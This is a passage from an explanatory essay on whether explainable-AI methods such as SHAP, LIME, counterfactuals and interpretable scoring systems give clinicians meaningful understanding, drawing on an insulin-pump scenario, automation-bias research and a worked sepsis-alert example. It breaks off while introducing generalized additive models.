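# Whether explainable AI can give clinicians a meaningful understanding of AI decisions in safety-critical care

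## What it means for a clinician to understand an AI system in use

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods meant to make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Medical AI is usually machine learning, which fits a mathematical model to many past cases and applies it to the next patient, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Much of it is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved more than 200 medical devices that use machine learning between 2015 and 2020, according to *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022). Most applications help with diagnosis, but developers have also built them for ambulance triage and for treating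 sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Many of these models are deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of arithmetic and contain too many learned numbers for anyone to read. This is a problem because hospitals rely on clinicians to catch a system's mistakes, which can do serious harm within minutes in an operating theatre or intensive care unit. A British parliamentary committee on AI concluded that no system with a substantial impact on someone's life should go into use without "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take", even if this delayed the use of neural networks. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), cites that demand and adds that researchers agree only to a limited extent on how to meet it.

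Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists use "explainability" for several related concepts, and that it has no universal definition. "Understanding" can also mean different things. For a program that warns of sepsis, it could mean knowing how the model computes, including what data it was trained on, what sort of network it is and how it turns measurements into a risk score. It could mean knowing why the model gave a particular output, for example that a fast pulse and low blood pressure pushed a patient's score above the alert threshold. Or it could mean knowing when to trust the model, which may raise many false alarms after surgery or miss sepsis in patients whose heart drugs keep the pulse slow.

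A person can understand how a model works, why it gave a particular output, or when to rely on it without understanding the other two. The engineer who built the network may not know why it flagged a particular patient. A doctor may read that the patient's pulse drove the score and still not realise that the score is unreliable for patients like him. A nurse who has worked with the alarm for a year may know very well when to doubt it without knowing how it works. Traditional XAI concentrates on showing how the algorithm works. Mamun, Novak and Salwei observe that this may help developers but often does little for people in real clinical situations. A clinician has to decide whether to act on an output, and most of the dispute over XAI in medicine is about how much it helps with that decision to know how the model works or why it gave the output.

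### Situation awareness

The sepsis example leaves out time. In critical care the patient changes while the clinician is looking at the screen, so an understanding of the system that was correct at noon may be out of date ten minutes later. Human factors research, the study of how people and equipment work together, covers this under situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1995, and the CIEHF white paper applies them to an anaesthetist at work. She perceives the patient's heart rate, breathing and oxygen saturation, the test results, the treatments so far and what her colleagues are doing. She comprehends the situation by putting these together well enough to explain, say, a sudden drop in one of the readings. She projects by anticipating how the patient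 will respond to a given drug at a given dose.

XAI researchers have borrowed Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but have partly shifted them from the situation to the machine. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), a paper on self-driving cars, uses them to describe awareness of what the machine decided, why, and what it will decide in a similar state later on. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) applies the first level to the state of the world and the other two to the machine's behaviour. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) reduces the levels to the questions "What?", "Why?" and "What if?". The last question matches Endsley's third level less closely than it seems to, because knowing what the system would have done with different data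 is not the same as knowing what it will do in the next hour. A clinician needs to be aware of both the patient and the machine, which is itself acting on the patient.

This is one reason why some researchers no longer locate awareness in a single person. The CIEHF white paper adopts the distributed model of situation awareness alongside Endsley's. In the distributed model, awareness is spread across the people and machines in a system, and none of them holds all of it. A monitor shows the heart trace, the electronic record holds the drug chart, and the nurse has noticed that the patient looks grey. Their views of the situation will differ, but they only need to be compatible, with the right information passing between them through talk, displays, alarms and data links. The model also describes software as "situationally aware", which can be accepted as a way of asking what data the software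 has without implying that it has a mind.

In *Stakeholder perceptions*, Sujan's group studied a drug pump. An earlier paper from the same project, *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019), shows how such a pump could go wrong through no fault in its model. If a doctor gives a drug by hand and nobody records it, the pump has no data on it and will set its rate as though the patient had never received it. Even an entirely accurate explanation of the pump's output would not mention the unrecorded drug. Only a person who knew about the drug and knew what data the pump was using could foresee the error.

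### The insulin pump

Sujan's group based its research on a scenario in which a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes is in intensive care with sepsis following pneumonia. He needs insulin through a drip. Too little leaves his blood sugar high, and too much can drive it dangerously low. The researchers chose insulin because lay people understand the aim and the clinical protocol is fairly simple. In 2019 they presented the scenario to 26 people, including patients, staff of an English hospital with a 16-bed intensive care unit, technology developers and regulators. The researchers describe the patient's care at three stages.

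At the manual stage, the nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, including the patient's identity, the prescription and the contents of the syringe, then programs the pump and starts it. She reviews the blood sugar results regularly and changes the rate according to the protocol. At the automated stage, barcodes replace the manual checks. If the barcodes match, the pump programs itself, selects its limits on the infusion rate (staff can override the soft limits but not the hard ones) and starts without further confirmation. It alerts the nurse to step in only when something on record, such as a steroid prescription, makes the standard protocol likely to fail. At the autonomous stage, the pump selects the protocol, reads the blood sugar continuously from a sampling device in a central vein, and adjusts the rate before expected changes. It works out a protocol for the individual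 patient within preset limits.

Endsley's levels, applied to the scenario, give the nurse a different job at each stage.

| Stage | Perceive | Comprehend | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Latest blood sugar, present rate, other drugs running | Why the sugar is moving, and which step of the protocol applies | Where the sugar will be at the next test, given the rate she has just set |
| Automated | The same, plus the programme and limits the pump selected and any request for help | Why the pump asked for help, or why it did not | Whether the standard protocol will work for this patient |
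| Autonomous | The trend in sugar, the trend in rate, and any warning of uncertainty | Whether a change of rate reflects the patient, a faulty reading or a bad adaptation | What the patient's body will do, how the pump will respond, and when it will reach its limits |

At the manual stage, the nurse knows why the infusion rate went up because she raised it herself. By the autonomous stage, the pump's designers have to give her that knowledge. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, imagine one way of doing so. The pump's model finds that the patient's response to insulin calls for a different dosing scale, with 70% confidence against 30% for keeping the current one. The pump makes the change and switches on an "uncertainty marker", which lets the nurse perceive that the decision was close. Whether she can comprehend the decision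 depends on what else the screen shows her and how many other screens need her attention. A patient in intensive care can receive six to twelve infusions at once.

Projection is harder still. A member of the hospital's staff gave interviewers an example. Suppose the plan was one or two millilitres of insulin an hour, the pump has gone up to four, and after 15 minutes the blood sugar is still 25, which is very high. Does the pump go to six, then eight, then twelve, and at what point does it alert someone? The alarm has to come early enough for the nurse to prepare, but an early alarm may be false. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* summarises the project behind this scenario. One of the project's six recommendations is that developers should design for situation awareness and for this moment of handover.

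No such pump is in routine use in intensive care. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, report that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to the electronic record. Without that link, a pump cannot take account of a steroid prescription. Self-adjusting insulin delivery does exist outside intensive care. In *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, a small pilot without a control group, 18 patients on ordinary wards used a system that ran in automated mode for a median of 95% of the time, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. Practice at the manual stage also varies. Nurses surveyed for *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units* reported different thresholds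 for starting insulin, methods of measuring glucose and intervals between checks.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Research on automation gives two reasons to doubt that reducing a nurse's manual work frees her attention for supervision.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. In the pump scenario, the patient needs tighter control of his blood sugar than usual because he has sepsis. The pump has managed other septic patients well, but this time it fails to detect the need, and a nurse who has come to rely on it may not notice either.

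Clinical studies have found effects of this kind with much simpler software. In one study cited by Sujan and colleagues (2019), doctors who were not heart specialists read electrocardiograms with the help of a computer's classification. Correct classifications improved their accuracy, while incorrect ones lowered it from 56% to 48%. In a study of electronic prescribing, decision support reduced errors when it worked, but raised them by around a third when it gave wrong advice or no warning. Telling people about a system's limits may not be enough. Researchers told 49 experienced drivers what a partly self-driving car could not do, then gave them a half-hour commute in it for a week. By the end, most had stopped watching the road and spent about 80% of the time on their phones or reading.

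These figures show that wrong advice does damage, but they do less to explain why. The CIEHF white paper warns against treating automation bias as the cause of an accident, because investigators already know the outcome. It suggests that designers instead look for where the interaction between person and machine breaks down.

The other reason is older and concerns how supervising an automated system affects the supervisor. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators to handle whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be an inexperienced one when she has to take over, which is when something unusual is wrong. Operators also lose track of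 the current state of the process, or never learn it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this. Even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

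She also saw that good automation can hide a failure by compensating for it. In 1985, two years after her paper, an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco. The autopilot corrected for the loss of thrust without alerting the crew, who discovered the problem only when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled into a dive. An insulin pump could hide a worsening infection in much the same way. If the patient's body responds less to insulin, the pump raises the rate and the blood sugar stays normal. The rising rate is the warning sign, but a nurse whose screen showed only the blood sugar would have no reason to check it.

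Bainbridge pointed out that a person cannot check a computer's decisions step by step in real time if it works faster and uses more variables than they can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the hospital installed the system because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should overrule it. Where people must monitor the details, Bainbridge argued, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

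It is uncertain how much of this applies on the ward. A 2014 simulator study of 16 Boeing 747 pilots, which Sujan and colleagues discuss in the 2020 paper, supports her only in part. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well despite little practice, but thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had suffered. There is little evidence from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that the studies it covered rarely discussed loss of skill or out-of-the-loop problems and had not tested them systematically over time. The interviews do suggest a plausible mechanism. An intensive care nurse told the researchers that automatic adjustment would save her only seconds, because she altered the pumps while assessing the patient. She also looked at him and talked to him on the walk to the pump,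 so if the task were automated, she might lose that chance to notice how he was doing.

### Appropriate reliance

If supervision can fail in these ways, an explanation needs a stricter test than whether clinicians like it. The usual test is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians can fall short by trusting the advice too much (automation bias) or by unduly rejecting good advice (algorithmic aversion). *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* treats these as the core risks of human-machine collaboration.

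The test needs two numbers, how often a doctor accepts the system's correct recommendations and how often she rejects its wrong ones, because her overall accuracy alone can mislead. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a doctor who accepts every recommendation will also be right 95 times in 100, but she will catch none of its five errors. An explanation that makes her more confident in every recommendation alike won't improve her decisions on the 95, and it will make her even less likely to object to the other five. An explanation improves safety only if it affects her differently when the system is right than when it is wrong.

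Clinicians can feel informed by an explanation without understanding the AI system. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026), clinicians compared ways of displaying the reasoning of a model that advises on intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube. They judged a heat map of each input's contribution over time the most useful and the best fit with their work. This preference matters because clinicians are unlikely to consult a display they find useless, but it doesn't show that they understood the model, and they can prefer an explanation that misleads them. The CIEHF white paper describes one way this happens. Because people explain things by causes while models work on correlations, a reader who sees a factor highlighted may well conclude that it is making the patient ill.

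AI systems can be explained in several ways. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how inputs lead to the output, as with a bedside score that adds up points. A post hoc explanation is produced after the output, by a method separate from the model's own computation. The most common post hoc kind is feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to one output; SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. A saliency map is feature attribution for images, shown as a heat map over the pixels. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Example-based explanations identify the training cases that most influenced a prediction. A chain-of-thought explanation is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes alongside its answer. Interactive explanation lets the user ask the system further questions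 and change the data to see what happens.

Five positions compete over what clinicians should have:

- Explain each output, because a clinician who sees what drove a recommendation can compare it with the patient and catch the ones that rest on the wrong thing.
- Use models that people can read directly, because an after-the-fact account of an opaque model may be false and lives should not depend on it.
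- Design for awareness and dialogue, because a clinician needs to stay in touch with a changing patient and a changing machine, and a static account of a single output cannot keep her there.
- Rely on testing, because rigorous trials and monitoring show whether a system helps patients, and medicine has long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully knows.
- Accept that some decisions have no explanation both true to the model and usable by a clinician, and settle who may use such systems, and who answers for them, on that basis.

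## The case for explaining each recommendation

People who want AI systems to explain every output point to how doctors already take advice from colleagues. If a colleague suggests a lower dose of an antibiotic, the doctor asks why. If the reason is the patient's kidney function, she can look up the test result. If she knows that the laboratory mixed up two samples that morning, she can disregard the advice and still trust her colleague. She can't check an AI system's reasoning in this way if it gives her only a risk score of 0.83.

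Abgrall and colleagues (2024) make the same comparison with a second opinion in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, which argues both sides of the question for intensive care. In a survey they cite, 71% of intensive care professionals either doubted that AI could be reliable for decisions in intensive care or were unsure. Some of that may be ordinary wariness of anything new, but they suspect that distrust of "black boxes", models whose workings nobody can follow, also contributes. A doctor who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation but is accountable for the outcome may hesitate either to follow it or to ignore it.

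### Checking advice against the patient

An explanation can show a clinician which of the recorded facts affected the recommendation, and she may know that one of them is wrong or means something unusual in this patient. An explanation of the insulin pump's output would not have mentioned the drug, though, because nobody had recorded it.

In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) argue that explaining each recommendation should work when every input has a clear meaning of its own, as in an electronic health record. If an explanation singles out body mass index and glucose, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds for the output. A single pixel, however, means nothing by itself. When a heat map highlights an area where the doctor sees a kidney, she cannot tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same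 place. Their defence of case-by-case explanation is therefore strongest for measurements and records, and they concede much of the criticism of explanations for images.

They also point out that doctors already weigh conflicting findings, such as a scan showing a mass that looks like an infection when the patient's blood tests show no sign of one. An AI output is one more uncertain finding, and knowing the reasons for it helps a doctor decide how much it adds. She learns little from a sepsis score based on the low blood pressure she is already worried about, but more from one based on a slow drift in laboratory results that she hasn't looked at. Without the reasons, she can't tell which kind of score she has and may count the same evidence twice.

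Explanations may be needed most in hospitals with the fewest resources. A doctor in a rich country can check an AI output by ordering another test or asking a specialist. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* points out that doctors in poorer countries often have no confirmatory test to order, so they depend more on understanding the output itself.

### Errors that a good average hides

A model can be right most of the time for bad reasons. Abgrall's article describes one that predicted deaths among intensive care patients from a large database of hospital records, using every variable its developers had. A closer look revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The link is real within that database, presumably because people send for a priest when they expect the patient to die, so using it would improve the model's measured accuracy on the same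 records. But the prediction will go wrong if the pattern of visits changes, and staff may then act too slowly or treat patients needlessly. The model's predictions also partly repeat what staff already expect.

DeGrave and colleagues examined models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Using saliency maps and a second network that altered the images to show what separated the classes, they found that some models relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the film. Abgrall and colleagues point out that doctors long estimated kidney function with formulas that included race, which widened disparities in diagnosis. They argue that clinicians can avoid repeating this mistake only if they can see how a model uses such data.

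Explanations exposed a fault in both examples, but researchers found the priest and the letter "R" while studying the models, not while treating patients. The examples therefore support explanation as a tool for developers more clearly than as a tool at the bedside. Cinà and colleagues argue that clinicians can catch such faults too. A doctor who sees "priest's visit" at the top of her patient's list will know that something is wrong, and her report may expose a problem affecting every patient. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a complex system will fail, so Cinà and colleagues want its users to help monitor it.

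This depends on the doctor being able to recognise the fault. A priest's visit is an obviously suspect factor, but a fast pulse looks plausible even when it stands in for something irrelevant. Conversely, Blackman and Veerapen record the hope that some odd correlations will turn out to be real biology that nobody had noticed. If so, a doctor who sees an unfamiliar factor may be looking at an error or a discovery.

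### Keeping people in control

Sceptics reply that a good trial will show whether a tool helps patients, whether or not anyone can explain its recommendations. Cinà and colleagues want both trials and explanations, because they argue that trials cannot prevent what they call loss of control. AI tools can become less reliable when the incoming data change, rely on spurious correlations, and treat some groups of patients worse than others. They can also spread through a health service quickly, so a fault can reach many people before anyone repeats the trial. Somebody has to notice when conditions no longer match those in which a tool worked, and clinicians who merely follow its instructions are poorly placed to do so.

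The sceptics' second reply is that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà's group answer that an AI system has more in common with an X-ray machine than with a pill. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. The comparison is fair but may prove less than they want, because it supports training in a system's weaknesses at least as well as it supports explaining every output. A radiographer knows how the machine works and how it fails in general, but she isn't given a separate reason for each picture.

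Some proponents of explaining each recommendation accept that explanations can be wrong and that people misread them. They argue that researchers also misuse p-values, yet nobody proposes abandoning significance testing. They propose better methods and training, which will help only if clinicians can tell a faulty explanation from a sound one.

The British parliamentary committee on AI accepted that the use of neural networks might have to be delayed until they can be fully explained. Cinà's group is less strict. They think the field is too immature for a hard requirement, and would let developers choose an explanation method as long as they justify the choice. Delay also harms the patients whom an accurate but unexplained system would have helped, so the committee's position holds only if uncaught errors would do more harm than the delay.

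### Reasons owed to patients

One argument for explaining recommendations doesn't depend on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, distinguish fair results from fair procedures. An accurate model helps make results fair by directing scarce resources to the people who will benefit most. A fair procedure requires more than accuracy, including that the people affected can learn the reasons for a decision and challenge them.

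Their example is the allocation of donor livers. For the past two decades, most countries have given priority to the patients at greatest risk of dying on the waiting list, using a score called MELD that combines three blood measurements. The United Kingdom's newer system uses 28 variables, seven from the donor and 21 from the recipient. It is harder to follow, but each variable has a linear relationship with the result, so an analyst can still work out how much each one contributed. Neural networks match donors to recipients more accurately still, but nobody can report how much weight they give each variable. Even if a network is not given a patient's address, occupation or ethnicity, a combination of clinical variables may carry the same information.

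A patient who drops down the list may die as a result, and Rueda's group think he is entitled to ask why. A model could be usually right and still have ranked him lower because of his postcode, so its accuracy doesn't answer his question.

Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy may matter more than explanation when nobody has to go without, as when there are three livers and no more than three suitable patients. They also report evidence that fits poorly with their case. When people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy in allocating scarce treatments, they tended to choose accuracy, as did most members of citizens' juries considering kidney transplants. Rueda and colleagues reply, correctly, that a vote cannot settle an ethical question, but these findings still weaken any suggestion that patients are demanding explanations even if accuracy suffers.

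Most bedside decisions don't involve rationing. In those decisions, the patient's claim to an explanation rests on consent, because patients can hardly weigh up a treatment if their doctor cannot give the reasons for it in their case. Abgrall and colleagues fear a new paternalism in which doctor and patient both defer to the AI because "computers know the best".

### How the methods produce a reason

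All these arguments assume that someone can supply the reason for a recommendation. For an opaque model, the usual way to do this is to leave the model unchanged, vary its inputs and record how the output changes.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's predicted risk and a baseline. An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which it changes the prediction, taken over every order in which one could reveal the inputs to the model:

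φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which only the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs give more than a million sets, so SHAP, the usual software, relies on approximations or shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Because most models cannot run with an input missing, SHAP also fills each gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

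LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a straight-line formula, to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real patient. The slopes of the formula are the explanation. The formula only has to be accurate for patients similar to this one and may be useless for the next patient.

A **saliency map** does a similar job for images. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map of regions.

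Several hundred algorithms now generate **counterfactual explanations** by searching for the smallest change in the input that would change the output. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank customer who learns that she would have got the loan if she had asked for $2,000 less. In medicine the search needs constraints, because it may otherwise suggest impossible changes, such as making the patient twenty years younger. A related method, **Anchors**, finds a rule, which is a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output, whatever the other inputs are.

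**Similar cases** are other patients shown to the clinician for comparison with the current one. They may have similar laboratory results or signs, or they may have a different diagnosis, for contrast. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a system called CheXplain that used contrasting cases because physicians had told its designers that they often compare normal and abnormal chest X-rays when making a decision.

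Systems that recommend treatment need a different kind of explanation. Many use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the consequences of actions. In medicine, it usually learns these from records of past patients. The system estimates a value for each available action, which is the total future reward expected if the doctor takes that action now and follows the system's recommendations afterwards. The designers decide what counts as reward, for example survival. The explanation is the **value difference** between two actions. Suppose the value is 0.62 for starting a drug that raises blood pressure and 0.60 for giving more fluid. The doctor can see that the drug scores only slightly higher. If the designers kept separate values for separate goals, she may also see that the drug scores 0.05 higher on survival and 0.03 lower on kidney damage. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*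 (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians found comparisons between alternative treatments particularly persuasive. But the values are estimates, and a gap of 0.02 may be smaller than the error in either of them.

### A sepsis alert worked through

A hypothetical model estimates the risk of sepsis from blood lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen) and blood pressure. When neither is known, it estimates the risk at 0.10. High lactate alone raises the estimate to 0.20, low blood pressure alone to 0.30, and the two together to 0.70. The hospital has set the alert to sound at 0.40.

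The patient has both signs, so the alert sounds. His risk is 0.60 above the baseline, and the Shapley calculation divides that rise between the two signs. With two inputs, there are only two possible orders in which to add them.

| Order of the signs | Lactate adds | Low pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then pressure | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pressure, then lactate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

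The screen shows a bar of 0.25 for lactate and one of 0.35 for blood pressure, which add up to the 0.60 rise. The doctor learns that the alert is based on these two readings and that blood pressure counted for more. She can then check both, since the cuff may have been loose, or the laboratory may have measured lactate in a sample drawn before the patient had any fluids.

Suppose the lactate result belongs to another patient. Without it, the model's prediction drops by 0.40 to 0.30, so the alert should not have sounded. Subtracting the lactate bar from the score instead gives 0.45, which is still high enough to trigger the alert. The results differ because the bar averages lactate's effect over both orders, while the doctor is asking only about the order in which the low pressure is already known.

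The discrepancy arises because the signs reinforce each other. Separately they add 0.10 and 0.20. Another 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them. The two bars don't show this interaction, but a doctor would want to know about it because low pressure with raised lactate is a mark of septic shock. A counterfactual explanation would do better here. If normal readings gave the same predictions as missing ones, it would show her that either a normal lactate or a normal pressure would have been enough to prevent the alert.

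LIME would produce different numbers from the same model. If it makes its altered copies by hiding signs, and halves a copy's weight for each hidden sign, the best-fitting formula gives lactate 0.30 and pressure 0.40. The two methods measure slightly different things, so neither is mistaken, but the doctor sees only a chart with two bars.

She could also overlook that the baseline of 0.10 depends on which patients the software's designers chose for comparison. If they had chosen intensive care patients with an average risk of 0.30, the bars would add up to a rise of 0.40 instead of 0.60 for the same patient with the same score. She could also take the fact that the bars add up correctly as evidence that the prediction is right, but they add up correctly even when the patient does not have sepsis.

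The most dangerous error is reading the bars as causes, as the CIEHF white paper warned. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on healthcare AI, uses almost the same case. A clinician who sees low blood pressure at the top of the list naturally concludes that sepsis made it fall. The attribution shows only that the model's score is higher when pressure is low. Sepsis may be the cause, but this patient may instead be bleeding. Treatment can lead to the same mistake, because a drug that raises his pressure will lower the score whether or not it does anything about an infection. Abgrall and colleagues praise models that name the factors behind each warning because doctors can then concentrate on the ones they can modify, but the attribution does not show that modifying them would help.

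### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians mostly say they want explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, with 64% agreeing strongly. They rated a box drawn round the suspicious area together with a written report highest, though half of the physicians also trusted false diagnoses.

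Developers seldom ask clinicians about the explanations their systems give. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% sought feedback from healthcare professionals. They then interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each saw the same patient's predicted risk of acute heart failure, with explanations from SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last. They liked SHAP's coloured bars, which they could take in quickly. Some liked counterfactuals as a guide to action, so the researchers warn against reading them as treatment advice.

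Seven of the 15 participants, however, were unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant, even though each explanation followed a brief introduction. Several wanted information the chart lacked, such as normal ranges and the trend over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little to him, but that he would call the patient at once if the risk had increased tenfold. Ten participants remarked that the explanation agreed with their own clinical reasoning. That's reassuring, but an explanation that people like because it matches what they already think may not help them much when they are wrong.

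*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* offers numerical evidence for the same conclusion. Clinicians rated how much each type of explanation improved their understanding of the model, and attribution averaged 0.74, compared with 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for rules. The gap is only about a fifth of the typical spread between individual ratings, and the clinicians were judging their own understanding.

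Some of SHAP's popularity may come from how designers present it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, for explaining a cancer risk calculator to medical students and members of the public. Occlusion-1 removes one input at a time and reports how the output changes (in the sepsis example, by 0.40 for lactate and 0.50 for pressure). Participants reported better comprehension and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers took format into account, only the written version of Occlusion-1 beat the SHAP charts, so participants may just have preferred text to charts.

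How much explanation clinicians want also depends on the decision. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse said that a recommendation about which bed to use needs less explaining than a diagnosis of pneumonia when the patient might have another lung disease. Another thought explanations mattered most for junior staff, who are still learning. A senior doctor said that a plausible explanation that conflicted with his own view would make him reconsider, the effect that supporters of explanation hope for. Liability may also affect what clinicians want. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that physicians already order extra tests and refer patients to specialists to protect themselves against malpractice claims, but that little research has examined how the same worry shapes what they need from an AI explanation.

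Several studies suggest that clinicians want more than a reason for each output, and that the reason may not be their first priority. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, combined six interviews with 41 questionnaires and found that healthcare professionals consistently asked for explanations but ranked clinical validation and freedom from bias above explainability as grounds for trust. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it. Pathologists in an older study, which *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) summarises, asked what data the developers had trained the system on and whether it leaned towards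 caution, which an explanation of a single output would not have told them.

The same problem arises with the kind of explanation people want. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared physicians with people standing in for patients in a study of diagnosis. The patient proxies were considerably more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were. Both groups valued explanations that give causes and mechanisms, which SHAP, LIME and saliency maps do not provide.

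## The case for models that can be read directly

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches all explain an opaque model from outside. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should rely on such explanations when lives or liberty are at stake. She reasons that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the hospital could use it in place of the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a clinician doesn't know which cases fall in the 10% where it is wrong.

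An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin's example is software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Age and criminal record correlate with race, so an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race even if the software never used race.

This argument works best against methods such as LIME, which imitate the model with a simpler one. Shapley values don't do this. The two bars in the sepsis example were correct, but they didn't show an interaction. Rudin also objects to omissions, and would rather call many such accounts "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

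She also thinks it is hard to combine an opaque model's output with knowledge from outside its data. COMPAS, a program widely used in courts, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the omission if they could read the model. Similarly, a nurse who could read the insulin pump's formula might notice that its entry for the unrecorded drug was blank.

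### Points, curves and named concepts

Scoring systems are the most familiar readable models in medicine, and physicians have written hundreds of them. One called 2HELPS2B estimates the risk of a seizure in hospital patients from their history and an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, give its rules, which in plain words are:

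| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be the start of a seizure | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |

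A patient who scores 0 has a risk below 5% and needs at least an hour of monitoring. A score of 1 means a risk of about 12% and 12 hours of monitoring, and a score of 2 or more means a risk above 25% and 24 hours.

Suppose a patient scores 2 because his EEG has isolated spikes and his notes record a seizure last year. His daughter then explains that the episode was a faint. The doctor takes off a point, leaving the score of 1 that the patient would have had if the notes had been correct from the start. In the sepsis example, taking off the bar for lactate gave the wrong answer. The scoring system avoids this error because its points add up. For the same reason, it cannot represent two signs whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, unless its designers include an item for the combination.

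Rudin wants software to choose the items and the points, because doctors find it hard to do this accurately by hand. In the simplest version, the software looks for the model that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of items

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the software adds an item only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

A **generalized additive model** replaces the points with a curve for each input:

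log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + …

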